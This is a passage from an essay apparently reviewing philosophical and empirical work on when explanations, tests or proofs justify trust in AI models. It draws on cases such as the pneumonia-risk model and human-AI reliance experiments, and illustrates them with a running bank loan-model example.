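This is good evidence that some explanations teach people where a system fails. It is less clear why X-ToM worked, because only its users had a dialogue, and interaction may help regardless of what the explanation contains. The measure is also imperfect, since someone may predict a failure only because an arm is hidden and any system would struggle to find it. Nobody had to act on a prediction, so the experiment measured something closer to knowledge than to trust. Jacovi and Miller also point out that this type of test can't check some contracts, because they can't be checked one case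 at a time. For example, "approves men and women at the same rate" is a claim about totals.

The two methods would work well together. The bank could ask officers where the model would fail, change the model, and ask again to see whether their knowledge had kept up with the change.

### The pneumonia model

The best argument for explaining whole models comes from a case where explanation led people to distrust a model. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk came from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients.

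Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

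The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A model that sent them home would have taken that care away. The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

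Distrust of the readable rules was warranted, because without the asthma rule doctors would have had no reason to object. Nobody had explained the neural networks, so the team inferred the flaw from a different model trained on similar data. They would have drawn the same conclusion even if the networks had not learned the flaw. Their distrust of the networks was well justified, but it did not depend on what the networks had actually learned. The readable model could also have missed flaws in the networks, and Caruana (2017) later asked what other bad patterns a neural network might contain.

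Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model, which has a separate graph for each feature, on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model also used ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. The graphs also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating this before changing the model.

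More tests on the same hospitals' records would have missed the asthma problem. An experiment could have exposed it, but only if doctors withheld intensive care from people who needed it. Reading the model was safer and quicker, and it may have prevented deaths. Anyone who argues that explanation is unnecessary has to account for this example.

But the explanation wasn't enough by itself, because the team also needed facts that weren't in the model. They had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous to see that anything was wrong, and that asthma patients went to intensive care to understand why the data showed the opposite. They also had to know what the model was for. If a hospital only wanted to forecast deaths among patients who would all get their usual treatment, the asthma rule would be accurate and the hospital could keep it. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues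 had the graphs but didn't know how hospitals had treated the patients, so they could only suspect a problem.

### Rules that people can see but can't make sense of

The doctors could judge the asthma rule because they knew how asthma affects people with pneumonia. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Even an expert has no obvious way to explain a link between skin cancer and surviving pneumonia. It would be wrong to dismiss the pattern on that basis, but there would be no good reason to accept it either.

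Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and entangled for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rules but can't work out why they would hold. Explaining a model can solve the first problem without solving the second.

Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company suggested that these people are informed consumers who make active choices. He may be right, but it is easy to invent a story like this. The two discovered this themselves when writing about a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They remembered the finding but had to look up which animal had been in the snow, because they disagreed and the explanation would have sounded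 just as convincing either way.

People who rely on intuition therefore have to decide what to do with strange rules. Engineers tend to remove rules that look wrong and keep the rest. But where a model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, some legal scholars would reject any rule that nobody can make sense of. The US Federal Reserve has similarly advised lenders that each feature in a credit model should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. This is a sensible precaution against hidden discrimination, but a lender that follows it gives up patterns that people wouldn't have thought of, and finding those patterns is much of the value of machine learning.

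This seriously limits intrinsic trust. If the loan model counts an applicant's choice of browser, the officer can understand the rule perfectly and still have no view on whether it is good reasoning. The rule then fails Jacovi and Miller's second condition, even if it is correct. To trust it, she would need other grounds, from test results or research into why the pattern holds.

Selbst and Barocas recommend that people also ask why a model has the rules it has, by looking at how its developers built it. A lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. That choice affects what the model predicts and which data the lender collects. Developers also choose how to label past cases, which features to include and how to handle unusual records. The finished model reflects these decisions but doesn't contain the reasons for them, so a loan officer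 could know every number in it and still need the developers' records. Such records would also help in cases like the asthma one, where the crucial fact was how the hospitals had treated the patients in the data.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose a loan officer learns that the model refused an applicant because of two late payments. She still doesn't know whether late payments are good evidence that someone won't repay, or whether it is fair to count them against a person who was in hospital at the time.

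Philosophers similarly distinguish between a person's motivating reasons, which led them to act, and normative or justifying reasons, which count in favour of the action. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who thinks he may have a disease that spreads through blood and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. That reason motivates him, but it isn't a good justification, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

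Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an algorithm's decision mainly need reasons that justify it. They think methods such as LIME neither explain nor justify decisions, because these methods approximate a model after the fact and don't track what matters morally. They still favour simple, readable models where these work, but even a readable model can be unjustifiable. They imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who learned about the car rule would trust the algorithm less.

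As they argue, the example shows that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, but it also supports the defenders of explanation. Patients who learn about the sports car rule have good reason for distrust, just as the doctors did in the asthma case. Someone who checked only the pattern of allocations could easily miss the rule, because few patients drive red sports cars.

Explanations can also help settle whether a decision is justified. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, a hospital decides to treat the sickest flu patients first, and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. Someone judging the policy has to know how the measure works and how sick the patients really are, and to have a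 view about what would be fair.

In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) call an algorithm justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability contributes more to trustworthiness than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. On this view, people still need an explanation of the decision and the world, but the model's computation matters only as far as it helps explain those.

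### How much is at stake

Two people who understand a justified and accurate model equally well may reasonably differ over whether to trust it. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a highly accurate model and a clear explanation of its behaviour aren't enough to produce trust, because trusting a model involves deciding to act on its output. That decision also depends on the user's interests, goals, resources and willingness to take risks.

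Suppose 90% of the applicants a model approves will repay their loans, and two lenders each earn $1,000 on every repaid loan. If the first lender loses $5,000 on each default, following the model's approvals earns it an average of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400 per loan. If the second loses $10,000 on each default, following them loses it an average of $100 per loan. Both lenders can have the same complete explanation of the model and believe the same things about it, but only the first should follow its approvals.

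Páez leaves open whether decision theory can fully account for trust in AI, and averages like these omit some of what he has in mind. A small lender that could go bankrupt after a few defaults might turn down a bet that a large bank would accept. One could also reply that stakes affect only whether a person accepts a risk, and that an explanation can still warrant their belief about how the model will perform.

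That reply seems right, but the stakes also determine how demanding the contract has to be. The first lender breaks even if 83.3% of approved applicants repay, and the second needs 90.9%. The model comfortably meets the first contract and narrowly misses the second. An explanation that shows roughly how well the model works might be enough for the first lender, but the second would need to know the repayment rate to within a percentage point.

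## Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

A lender that breaks even only if 90.9% of approved applicants repay needs to know the repayment rate precisely, and it can measure that rate by testing the model. If it follows 10,000 approved loans to the end and 90% of the borrowers repay, the true rate probably lies between 89.4% and 90.6%, so the model isn't good enough. Even a complete explanation of the model wouldn't give the lender this rate, because repayment also depends on the borrowers.

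Several philosophers think that if tests show an AI model does what it is supposed to do, people have good grounds to trust it, even without an explanation.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't know exactly how it works. Trials have shown that it helps, which is a good reason to prescribe it.

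London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues for judging medical AI in the same way. He describes an older standard, from research on expert systems, which requires a system or the expert using it to show how a recommendation follows from the causes at work and the principles of the field. Doctors often can't meet this standard, because medicine has lacked a theory of why many of its treatments work. London sees no reason to demand more of AI. He thinks that where people know little about the underlying causes, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one can harm patients, for example by leaving diseases undiagnosed.

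The comparison with drugs is persuasive, but many models have not been tested as rigorously. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to receive the drug by chance, so if the treated patients do better, the cause must be the drug or luck, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Tests of a model often just compare its outputs with old records. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test despite its dangerous asthma rule.

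In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) describes the Validation View, under which doctors may use a black box's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. A bank could meet a similar standard by letting its loan model decide for a random half of applicants and comparing the losses with those from the other half. It could also approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, to see how many repay.

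### What counts as evidence of reliability

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have developed this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. On their account, people are justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could accept a chemotherapy dose from a black-box system because the system is reliable.

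The theory needs some way to establish that a process is reliable. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* lists its four kinds of evidence, which are easy to apply to the loan model:

1. **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that the program does what its specification requires, and compare its recommendations with what borrowers actually did.
2. **Robustness analysis.** They make small changes that shouldn't matter, such as rounding incomes to the nearest $100, and check that the recommendations rarely change.
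3. **The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.** They find out how similar models have worked at other banks.
4. **Expert knowledge.** People who understand lending consider whether the model's inputs could be evidence about repayment at all.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, shows why expert knowledge belongs on the list. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test, but the theory would still count it as unreliable because experts know that face shape isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

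This makes computational reliabilism more plausible than an appeal to accuracy alone, but leaves room for explanation. Experts can reject the face system knowing only its inputs and outputs, but doctors could reject the pneumonia model only because someone had read the asthma rule in a related model. Ferrario and Loi also point out that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves, writing both that more transparency isn't always necessary and that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, to establish a black box's reliability. Ferrario and Loi think the first statement fits the theory better.

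The list doesn't settle what to do when the evidence conflicts, for example when a very accurate model changes its recommendation because someone rounded an income figure. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a doctor can have good reason to believe an output without being justified in acting on it.

### Kinds of trust that suit AI

People often want more than reliable behaviour from someone they trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust in general as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. This is why people feel betrayed when a friend reveals their secret, but not when a light bulb stops working.

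In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, the philosopher Sam Baron argues that whether trust requires explanation depends on what trust involves beyond reliance. If you trust someone to look after your cat, you may expect them to do it out of goodwill or a sense of moral obligation. That expectation is reasonable only if you understand why they act as they do, so this strong kind of trust does require something like an explanation. But Baron thinks it would be a mistake to trust today's AI systems in this way, because they lack the mental life that goodwill requires. He also discussed his argument in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone.

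More moderate kinds of trust do suit AI. One is to rely on a system without constantly questioning whether to use it, as most people do with their cars. Another is to give a system authority to make certain decisions, as someone might with a lawyer, and expect it to work as its makers have said it will. Baron thinks a good record is enough for both. He imagines finding an alien device in a field that proves very good at recommending recipes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle, but after enough of its recipes have turned out well, it seems reasonable to rely on it.

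Believing that a model will keep its contract is one of these moderate kinds of trust, since it involves no expectation of goodwill. If Baron is right, people can have this trust without an explanation. But he has shown only that explanation isn't necessary. The argument for explaining whole models could still succeed, because it claims that a complete explanation would give people good grounds for trust, and there can be other grounds too. Baron also says that explanations can make it easier to rely on a system, and he thinks a society might be morally healthier if it used systems people understood, even if some efficiency were lost.

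Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. In "Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness", Ning Fan objects that an opaque system cannot appropriately be trusted. Robertson (2025) defends Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, arguing that the case for such trust is stronger than Fan holds.

Robertson seems right here, but a sound inductive basis can be hard to get. The alien device is easy to test because its owner can taste every dish within an hour, and a bad recipe ruins only a dinner. The bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Meanwhile, a recession could change which borrowers default. The loan model's opacity doesn't make trust in it inappropriate, but its record is much weaker evidence than the device's.

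### Trust as relying without checking

Ferrario and Loi go further than Baron. They argue that explanations don't merely fail to be necessary for a user's trust in a model but don't add to it at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To trust a model is to believe that it is reliable and, because of that belief, to rely on it with little monitoring.
2. Explanations therefore add to a user's trust only if they help to justify the belief, and through it a reduction in monitoring.
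3. Explanations don't measure how reliable a model is. Tests do, and they work without explanations.
4. What explanations do well is help people examine outputs, for instance to decide whether a suspicious one is a mistake. Examining outputs is a form of monitoring.
5. Explanations therefore don't add to the justified trust of the person who uses the model.

Ferrario and Loi respond to the objection that engineers use explanations to find and fix faults before anyone relies on a model. They argue that users then have reason to trust the repaired model because it does well in tests, regardless of how the engineers found the faults. They add that it would be a mistake to consider an explainable model tested a few times more reliable than a black box that has succeeded in many more cases of many more kinds.

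This reply works against anyone who treats an explanation as a substitute for testing. But explanations that help people check outputs may also reduce the need for checking, because what someone learns from one check can show them what they don't need to check later.

Suppose 80 of the loan model's 100 errors fall among the 120 self-employed applicants. An officer who doesn't know this may feel she has to check all 1,000 recommendations. After reading a few hundred explanations, she notices that the model treats irregular income as a sign of default, and suspects that it is wrong about the self-employed. The bank counts the errors in each group and finds that she is right. She now has good reason to check only those 120 applications closely and rely on the same model for the other 880, where it is right 97.7% of the time.

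In a footnote, Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can increase trust in future uses of a model, but only by leading to a more reliable model. They say that independent tests must then establish the improvement, and they call explanation's contribution "indirect and inessential". The officer's case doesn't fit this description, because she relies more on a model that is no more reliable than before. Ferrario and Loi could fairly reply that the error count, not the explanation, justifies her new confidence.

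But the bank had to know which group to count. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 9,120 groups that share a particular combination of three. If the bank flagged every group with an error rate so high that chance would produce it only 1% of the time, it would flag about 90 groups even if the errors were spread evenly. The explanation gave the officer one group to test and a sensible reason to test it. This contribution was indirect, but the bank might not have found the pattern without it.

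For some contracts, an explanation can also replace monitoring. If none of the twelve lines in the bank's scorecard uses postcodes, nobody needs to watch for cases where an applicant's postcode lowered the score. The bank would still need to check whether other features, such as housing type, act as substitutes for postcodes.

One of Ferrario and Loi's own examples suggests that they partly accept that explanations can justify less monitoring. They describe a doctor who justifiably uses a medical AI with almost no monitoring. The doctor has used it many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers who designed it. Those discussions would seem irrelevant if explanations could never justify less monitoring. Ferrario and Loi's argument is more convincing for local explanations, which people usually consult when already examining a particular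 output.

Ferrario and Loi do think explanations can support another kind of trust. A patient usually deals with a doctor who uses a model, not directly with the model, so the patient has to decide whether to trust the two together, a pair Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a model about whether a patient has skin cancer. The model is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the output depended mainly on parts of the photograph far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist good reason to ignore the model in this case. If doctors can often identify such cases, the pair will be more reliable than the model alone.

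The public can trust a deployed model partly because the people who use it don't trust it completely.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Whether they do depends on how people use them. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were less likely to correct its worst mistake.

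### When a good record stops holding

Anyone who trusts a model because it tested well assumes that it will keep working as it did in the tests. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone can't justify this assumption for deep networks.

Engineers usually test a network on cases they held back from training but drew from the same source. A high score is good evidence that the network will do well on more cases from that source, but the cases it handles in use may be different. Training can also produce many networks that score equally well but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. One version of the loan model might rely on late payments and another on the applicant's brand of phone, because this year people with a certain brand often pay late. Both versions would test equally well until people changed their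 phones. If engineers could see what each version relied on, they could discard the one that used phone brand, but the networks' opacity makes this difficult.

Rare events also make it hard to establish reliability by testing. In many areas, extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A value above 5 comes up about once in 3.5 million draws from a standard bell curve, but about once in 16 draws from the standard Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails. Even a large test set may contain only a few of the strange cases that will come up when a model is used, and the next one may be unlike any of them.

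Duede thinks people can rely on some things without understanding them. Astronomers used telescopes before anyone could explain how lenses bend light, and people used mercury thermometers when they knew only that mercury expands with heat. These instruments are reliable because a physical process connects them to what they measure, and within known limits that process always works the same way. A computer simulation has no such connection, but scientists know the principles it follows and when those principles apply. A deep network also lacks the physical connection, and scientists don't know what principles it follows.

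This points to a weakness in London's comparison. An unexplained drug is more like a thermometer, because it works through body chemistry, which varies little between hospitals, while a model may have learned a pattern that depends on how one hospital keeps its records. Drugs also fail in groups that the trials left out, so the difference is one of degree, but because of it a model needs testing again whenever it moves to a new place or the place changes.

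Duede assumes that scientists can sometimes be justified in relying on deep networks, and argues that philosophers need a new account of why. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that induction can always go wrong, even in science done entirely by people. That is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't help the bank decide how far to rely on its model's record, because that depends on how much conditions have changed.

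Even when conditions stay the same, a system with a strong record can consistently fail at something it is trusted to do. Suppose a company's driverless cars cover 100 million miles and injure half as many people per mile as human drivers do. That would be strong evidence of safety, even if nobody understood the software. But the same cars might drive into every closed road they came to, and the injury rate might not reveal it.

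The cars could keep the contract "cause fewer injuries than human drivers" while breaking the contract "obey road closures". An average over all roads is also very weak evidence about rare situations. If one mile in a million involved a closure, the cars could handle all 100 such miles in 100 million badly without much effect on the average.

A regulator who saw this could sensibly keep the cars off the roads where they misbehaved, even without an explanation of the software. An explanation might reveal the problem earlier, but only if someone thought to ask how the cars respond to closures, and that person could also set up a closure on a test track.

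Even on familiar tasks, a single accuracy figure may not show how a model fails. Suppose the bank uses a second model to read incomes from payslips, and it is right 97% of the time. If its mistakes are random, the chance that it reads a payslip correctly five times in a row is only about 86% (0.97⁵). If it always fails on the same 3% of payslips, perhaps the handwritten ones, it will read the other 97% correctly all five times.

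The bank could catch most random mistakes by having the model read each payslip several times, since the answers would differ. This wouldn't catch mistakes the model makes every time, so the bank would have to find out which payslips cause them.

The relevant figure depends on the contract. The figure for a single reading is enough for a bank that only wants to know how many readings will be right. If the bank has also promised to treat identical applications alike, it needs to know how often repeated readings agree.

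This somewhat supports the case for testing, because a better test is enough to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The bank can run the model several times on payslips whose figures it already knows, without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

### Decisions that doctors and patients share

Tests can show that a treatment usually works, but a patient still has to decide whether she wants it. Holm argues that doctors therefore sometimes need an explanation as well as validation.

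Holm's argument rests on shared decision-making, the principle that doctor and patient should consider the options together, using the best evidence and the patient's values. In an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, a black box ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor knows the system is accurate and knows what side effects to expect. But when the patient asks why this treatment is more likely to work than a less drastic one, the doctor can't answer. Holm doesn't think it is enough to tell the patient that the system has done well in tests.

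Holm limits the claim to decisions that doctors and patients should share, and accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated system without an explanation. Holm also takes seriously the objection that current explanations may not help. A heat map can show which part of a scan mattered, but not which features of that part the model used, and doctors tend to assume they were the same features they noticed themselves. Holm replies that written descriptions could provide some of the missing information, and that better methods may follow.

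The patient in this example clearly needs to know more, but much of it isn't about the model's computation. She needs to know how likely she is to survive with each treatment, how certain those figures are, and what her life would be like afterwards. She also needs to know what the system ranked the treatments by. If it ranked them only by survival, she might reasonably choose one with a slightly lower chance of survival that leaves her able to do what she cares about. Good trials and a clear account of the system's goal would provide most of this information.

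Suppose the system recommended surgery because of something unusual in a patient's scan. The average results for other patients wouldn't reveal that, but a local explanation might. Her doctor could then check the finding, and she could weigh it for herself. Holm's argument therefore gives doctors a reason to want explanations of particular recommendations, but much less reason to want a complete explanation of the model.

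### Testing the people along with the model

Accuracy is usually measured for the model alone, but a person often makes the final decision. Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore want more than accuracy. In one experiment he cites, people were slightly worse at detecting fake hotel reviews with advice from a model that was 86% accurate than without it.

Buijsman also looks at what happens after a mistake. Someone who thinks a bank has reasoned badly about them needs to know its reasoning before they can argue against it. Engineers find it easier to prevent a mistake from recurring if they know why it happened. Sometimes they can work out the cause from the outputs. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Subtler mistakes may be much harder to diagnose.

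He admits that most studies find that common explanation methods do little to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because the methods don't give people real understanding, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did help. He may be right, but this makes his view hard to refute, since anyone can say after a failed experiment that the explanation wasn't good enough.

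His practical proposal doesn't depend on better explanations. He recommends giving AI a different job, so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the model. He discusses three examples:

- One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, doesn't estimate whether a patient has it. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run. Doctors then base the diagnosis on test results that they already know how to interpret.
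- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI examined each scan separately, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests. The arrangement saved a great deal of work and detected more cancers.
- A health insurer lets an AI approve claims that score highly enough. The rest go to an employee, who assesses them without any AI advice, so there is always someone who can explain a refusal.

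The bank could copy the insurer by approving high-scoring applicants automatically and giving the others to an officer who doesn't see the score. This would protect applicants from unexplained refusals, but a mistaken approval can still hurt the borrower as well as the bank. When an insurer wrongly pays a claim, it loses money but the claimant is better off.

Buijsman uses these problems to argue against relying on accuracy, and he is right that accuracy is not enough. But he concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite them, there is no outcome-based objection to it. Someone who believes in testing can accept his whole argument and extend the tests to measure what people and the model achieve together. Ferrario and Loi say that such tests are hard to do on a large scale, and suggest that explainability can stand in for them. The Swedish study shows that they are possible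 at least sometimes. London's comparison also requires them, since a drug trial measures how patients do when doctors prescribe the drug.

### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes avoid having to trust a model by checking its output. Suppose an AI model writes a program and a mathematical proof that the program can't crash with a memory error. If the proof is in a suitable formal language, a separate program called a proof checker can verify every step.

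The checker would reject a bad proof, so nobody needs to know how the model found the proof or how often the model fails. Trust in the proved property is warranted because it depends on the property being true. A proof is better evidence than a test record because it covers every input it mentions, including those nobody tested.

A formal proof covers only what it states. If it shows that a program won't crash on inputs up to a certain size, a larger input might still cause a crash. The program can also calculate the wrong answer without crashing. People still have to trust the proof checker and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means.

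Most contracts for AI models are much harder to state precisely. Researchers have proved accuracy figures for tiny networks, but no formula determines which treatment a patient should choose. The bank could ask for proofs about the software that stores its applications and passes them to the loan model. An engineer who trusted that software because of its proofs wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. She would also have no reason to extend her trust to the AI's next program if it came without a proof.

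## Deciding when to follow a single output

A loan officer can have excellent grounds for trusting her bank's model and still not know whether to follow its recommendation on a particular application. Suppose she has read careful tests of the model and correctly believes that it is right for 900 of 1,000 applicants. She has the same reason to follow every recommendation, because as far as she can tell each has a 90% chance of being right. If she has nothing else to go on, her best policy is to follow all 1,000, including the 100 that are wrong. To do better, she needs information that varies from one application to the next.

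### Three officers with the same model

The model recommends either approving or refusing, so an officer who rejects its advice chooses the opposite. She is therefore right whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation and wrong whenever she rejects a right one. Here are three officers who handle the same 1,000 applications, with overreliance as a share of the wrong recommendations and underreliance as a share of the right ones:

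| | Right advice followed (of 900) | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 855 | 80 | 5% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Ben | 891 | 95 | 1% | 95% | 89.6% |
| Carla | 855 | 30 | 5% | 30% | 92.5% |
| The model alone | 900 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |

Ana catches 20 of the model's errors and Ben catches only 5, but Ben makes more correct decisions because he seldom overrules the model when it is right. If the bank ranked the two by accuracy, it would prefer the officer who is worse at spotting errors. The model alone is right more often than either of them, and only Carla makes more correct decisions than the model.

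An officer gets one more decision right than if she had followed the model every time for each wrong recommendation she rejects, and one fewer for each right recommendation she rejects. She therefore beats the model only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. Ana rejects 65, of which 20 (31%) are wrong. Only six or seven would have been wrong if she had picked 65 at random, so she has some ability to spot the model's errors, but not enough to justify rejecting so many. Carla rejects 115, of which 70 (61%) are wrong, so she beats the model.

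This is a demanding standard for an explanation. An officer should overrule a model that is right 90% of the time only if something about the application raises the chance of error from 10% to more than 50%. The threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but even then a vague feeling that something is wrong may not be enough.

### Telling influence from agreement

Ana followed 80 wrong recommendations, but the table doesn't show how many of those mistakes she would have made without the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by asking people for an answer before they see the advice. They then count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

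- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep a right first answer against wrong advice.

Suppose Ana would be right about 800 applicants by herself. Her first answer is wrong for 150 of the 900 applicants the model gets right. She switches to the model's answer for 105 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. Her first answer is right for 50 of the 100 applicants the model gets wrong. She keeps 20 of those answers, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. For the other 50 applicants the model gets wrong, her first answer makes the same mistake as the model.

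Of her 80 cases of overreliance, therefore, she gave up a right answer in 30, and the model's output matched her own wrong answer in 50. The bank might prevent the 30 by changing how it presents the advice, but she needs better training in lending to avoid the other 50. The model has also helped her, raising her correct decisions from 800 to 875.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, an April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, found 22 studies that measured it by what people did. Ten used plain rates of following right and wrong advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two also considered cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, and assessed whether the AI's influence on the final decision was good or bad.

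Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. That is a weakness, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would have zero overreliance but be right about only 100 applicants. Raees and Papangelis also warn that people's ratings of their own trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether they rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the studies tested people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI, so their results may not carry over to professionals using real systems.

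Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance on an AI by how each case turns out. They imagine a loan officer who gets the same AI advice on two identical applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the usual definition, the officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart. They prefer to ask whether she follows the AI when it is more likely than she is to be right, which they call strategy-graded reliance.

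They have a point, especially about loans. If 100 approved applicants look the same in every respect and 10 of them will default, an officer who follows all 100 approvals has done nothing wrong, yet the usual measure counts 10 cases of overreliance. No explanation of the model could prevent those 10 cases. The outcome-based rates are still useful for comparing groups of people who see the same cases, as long as nobody expects overreliance to reach zero.

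Good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. When there are many possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld give the example of two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right. One is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI, while the other goes from 50% to 55%.

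### What explanations do to people's choices

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw a model's advice, and could then change their answer. Half also saw LIME's explanations, shown as highlighted words. Everyone earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

The model was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right about half of them. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study. Buijsman goes too far in using the experiment to show that accurate advice can fail to help people, because the advice participants received was no better than chance.

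| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice (p = 0.05). They also made people slightly less likely to resist wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the group with explanations and fell by about 1.6 in the group without them. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, though the effect is small.

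A simple reading of the 71.9% is that people usually stuck to their first answer, whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead read it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But without explanations, people switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they were hardly telling the two apart. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, which suggests that the highlighted words helped a little.

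The experiment also measured trust, and the explanations had no detectable effect on it. People who trusted the model more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right, but also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. This fits Visser and colleagues' point that raising trust overall reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Other experiments have found that explanations have much the same effect. Early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Explanations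 did not add to this improvement, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared kinds of explanation using Schemmer and colleagues' two measures. People switched to correct advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only listed important features. But they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and each effect could be anywhere from about 1% or less to 25% or more.

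In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed advice was no different for right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. If people follow all advice a little more often, and most of it is right, overall appropriate reliance improves, which is also how Ben beats Ana.

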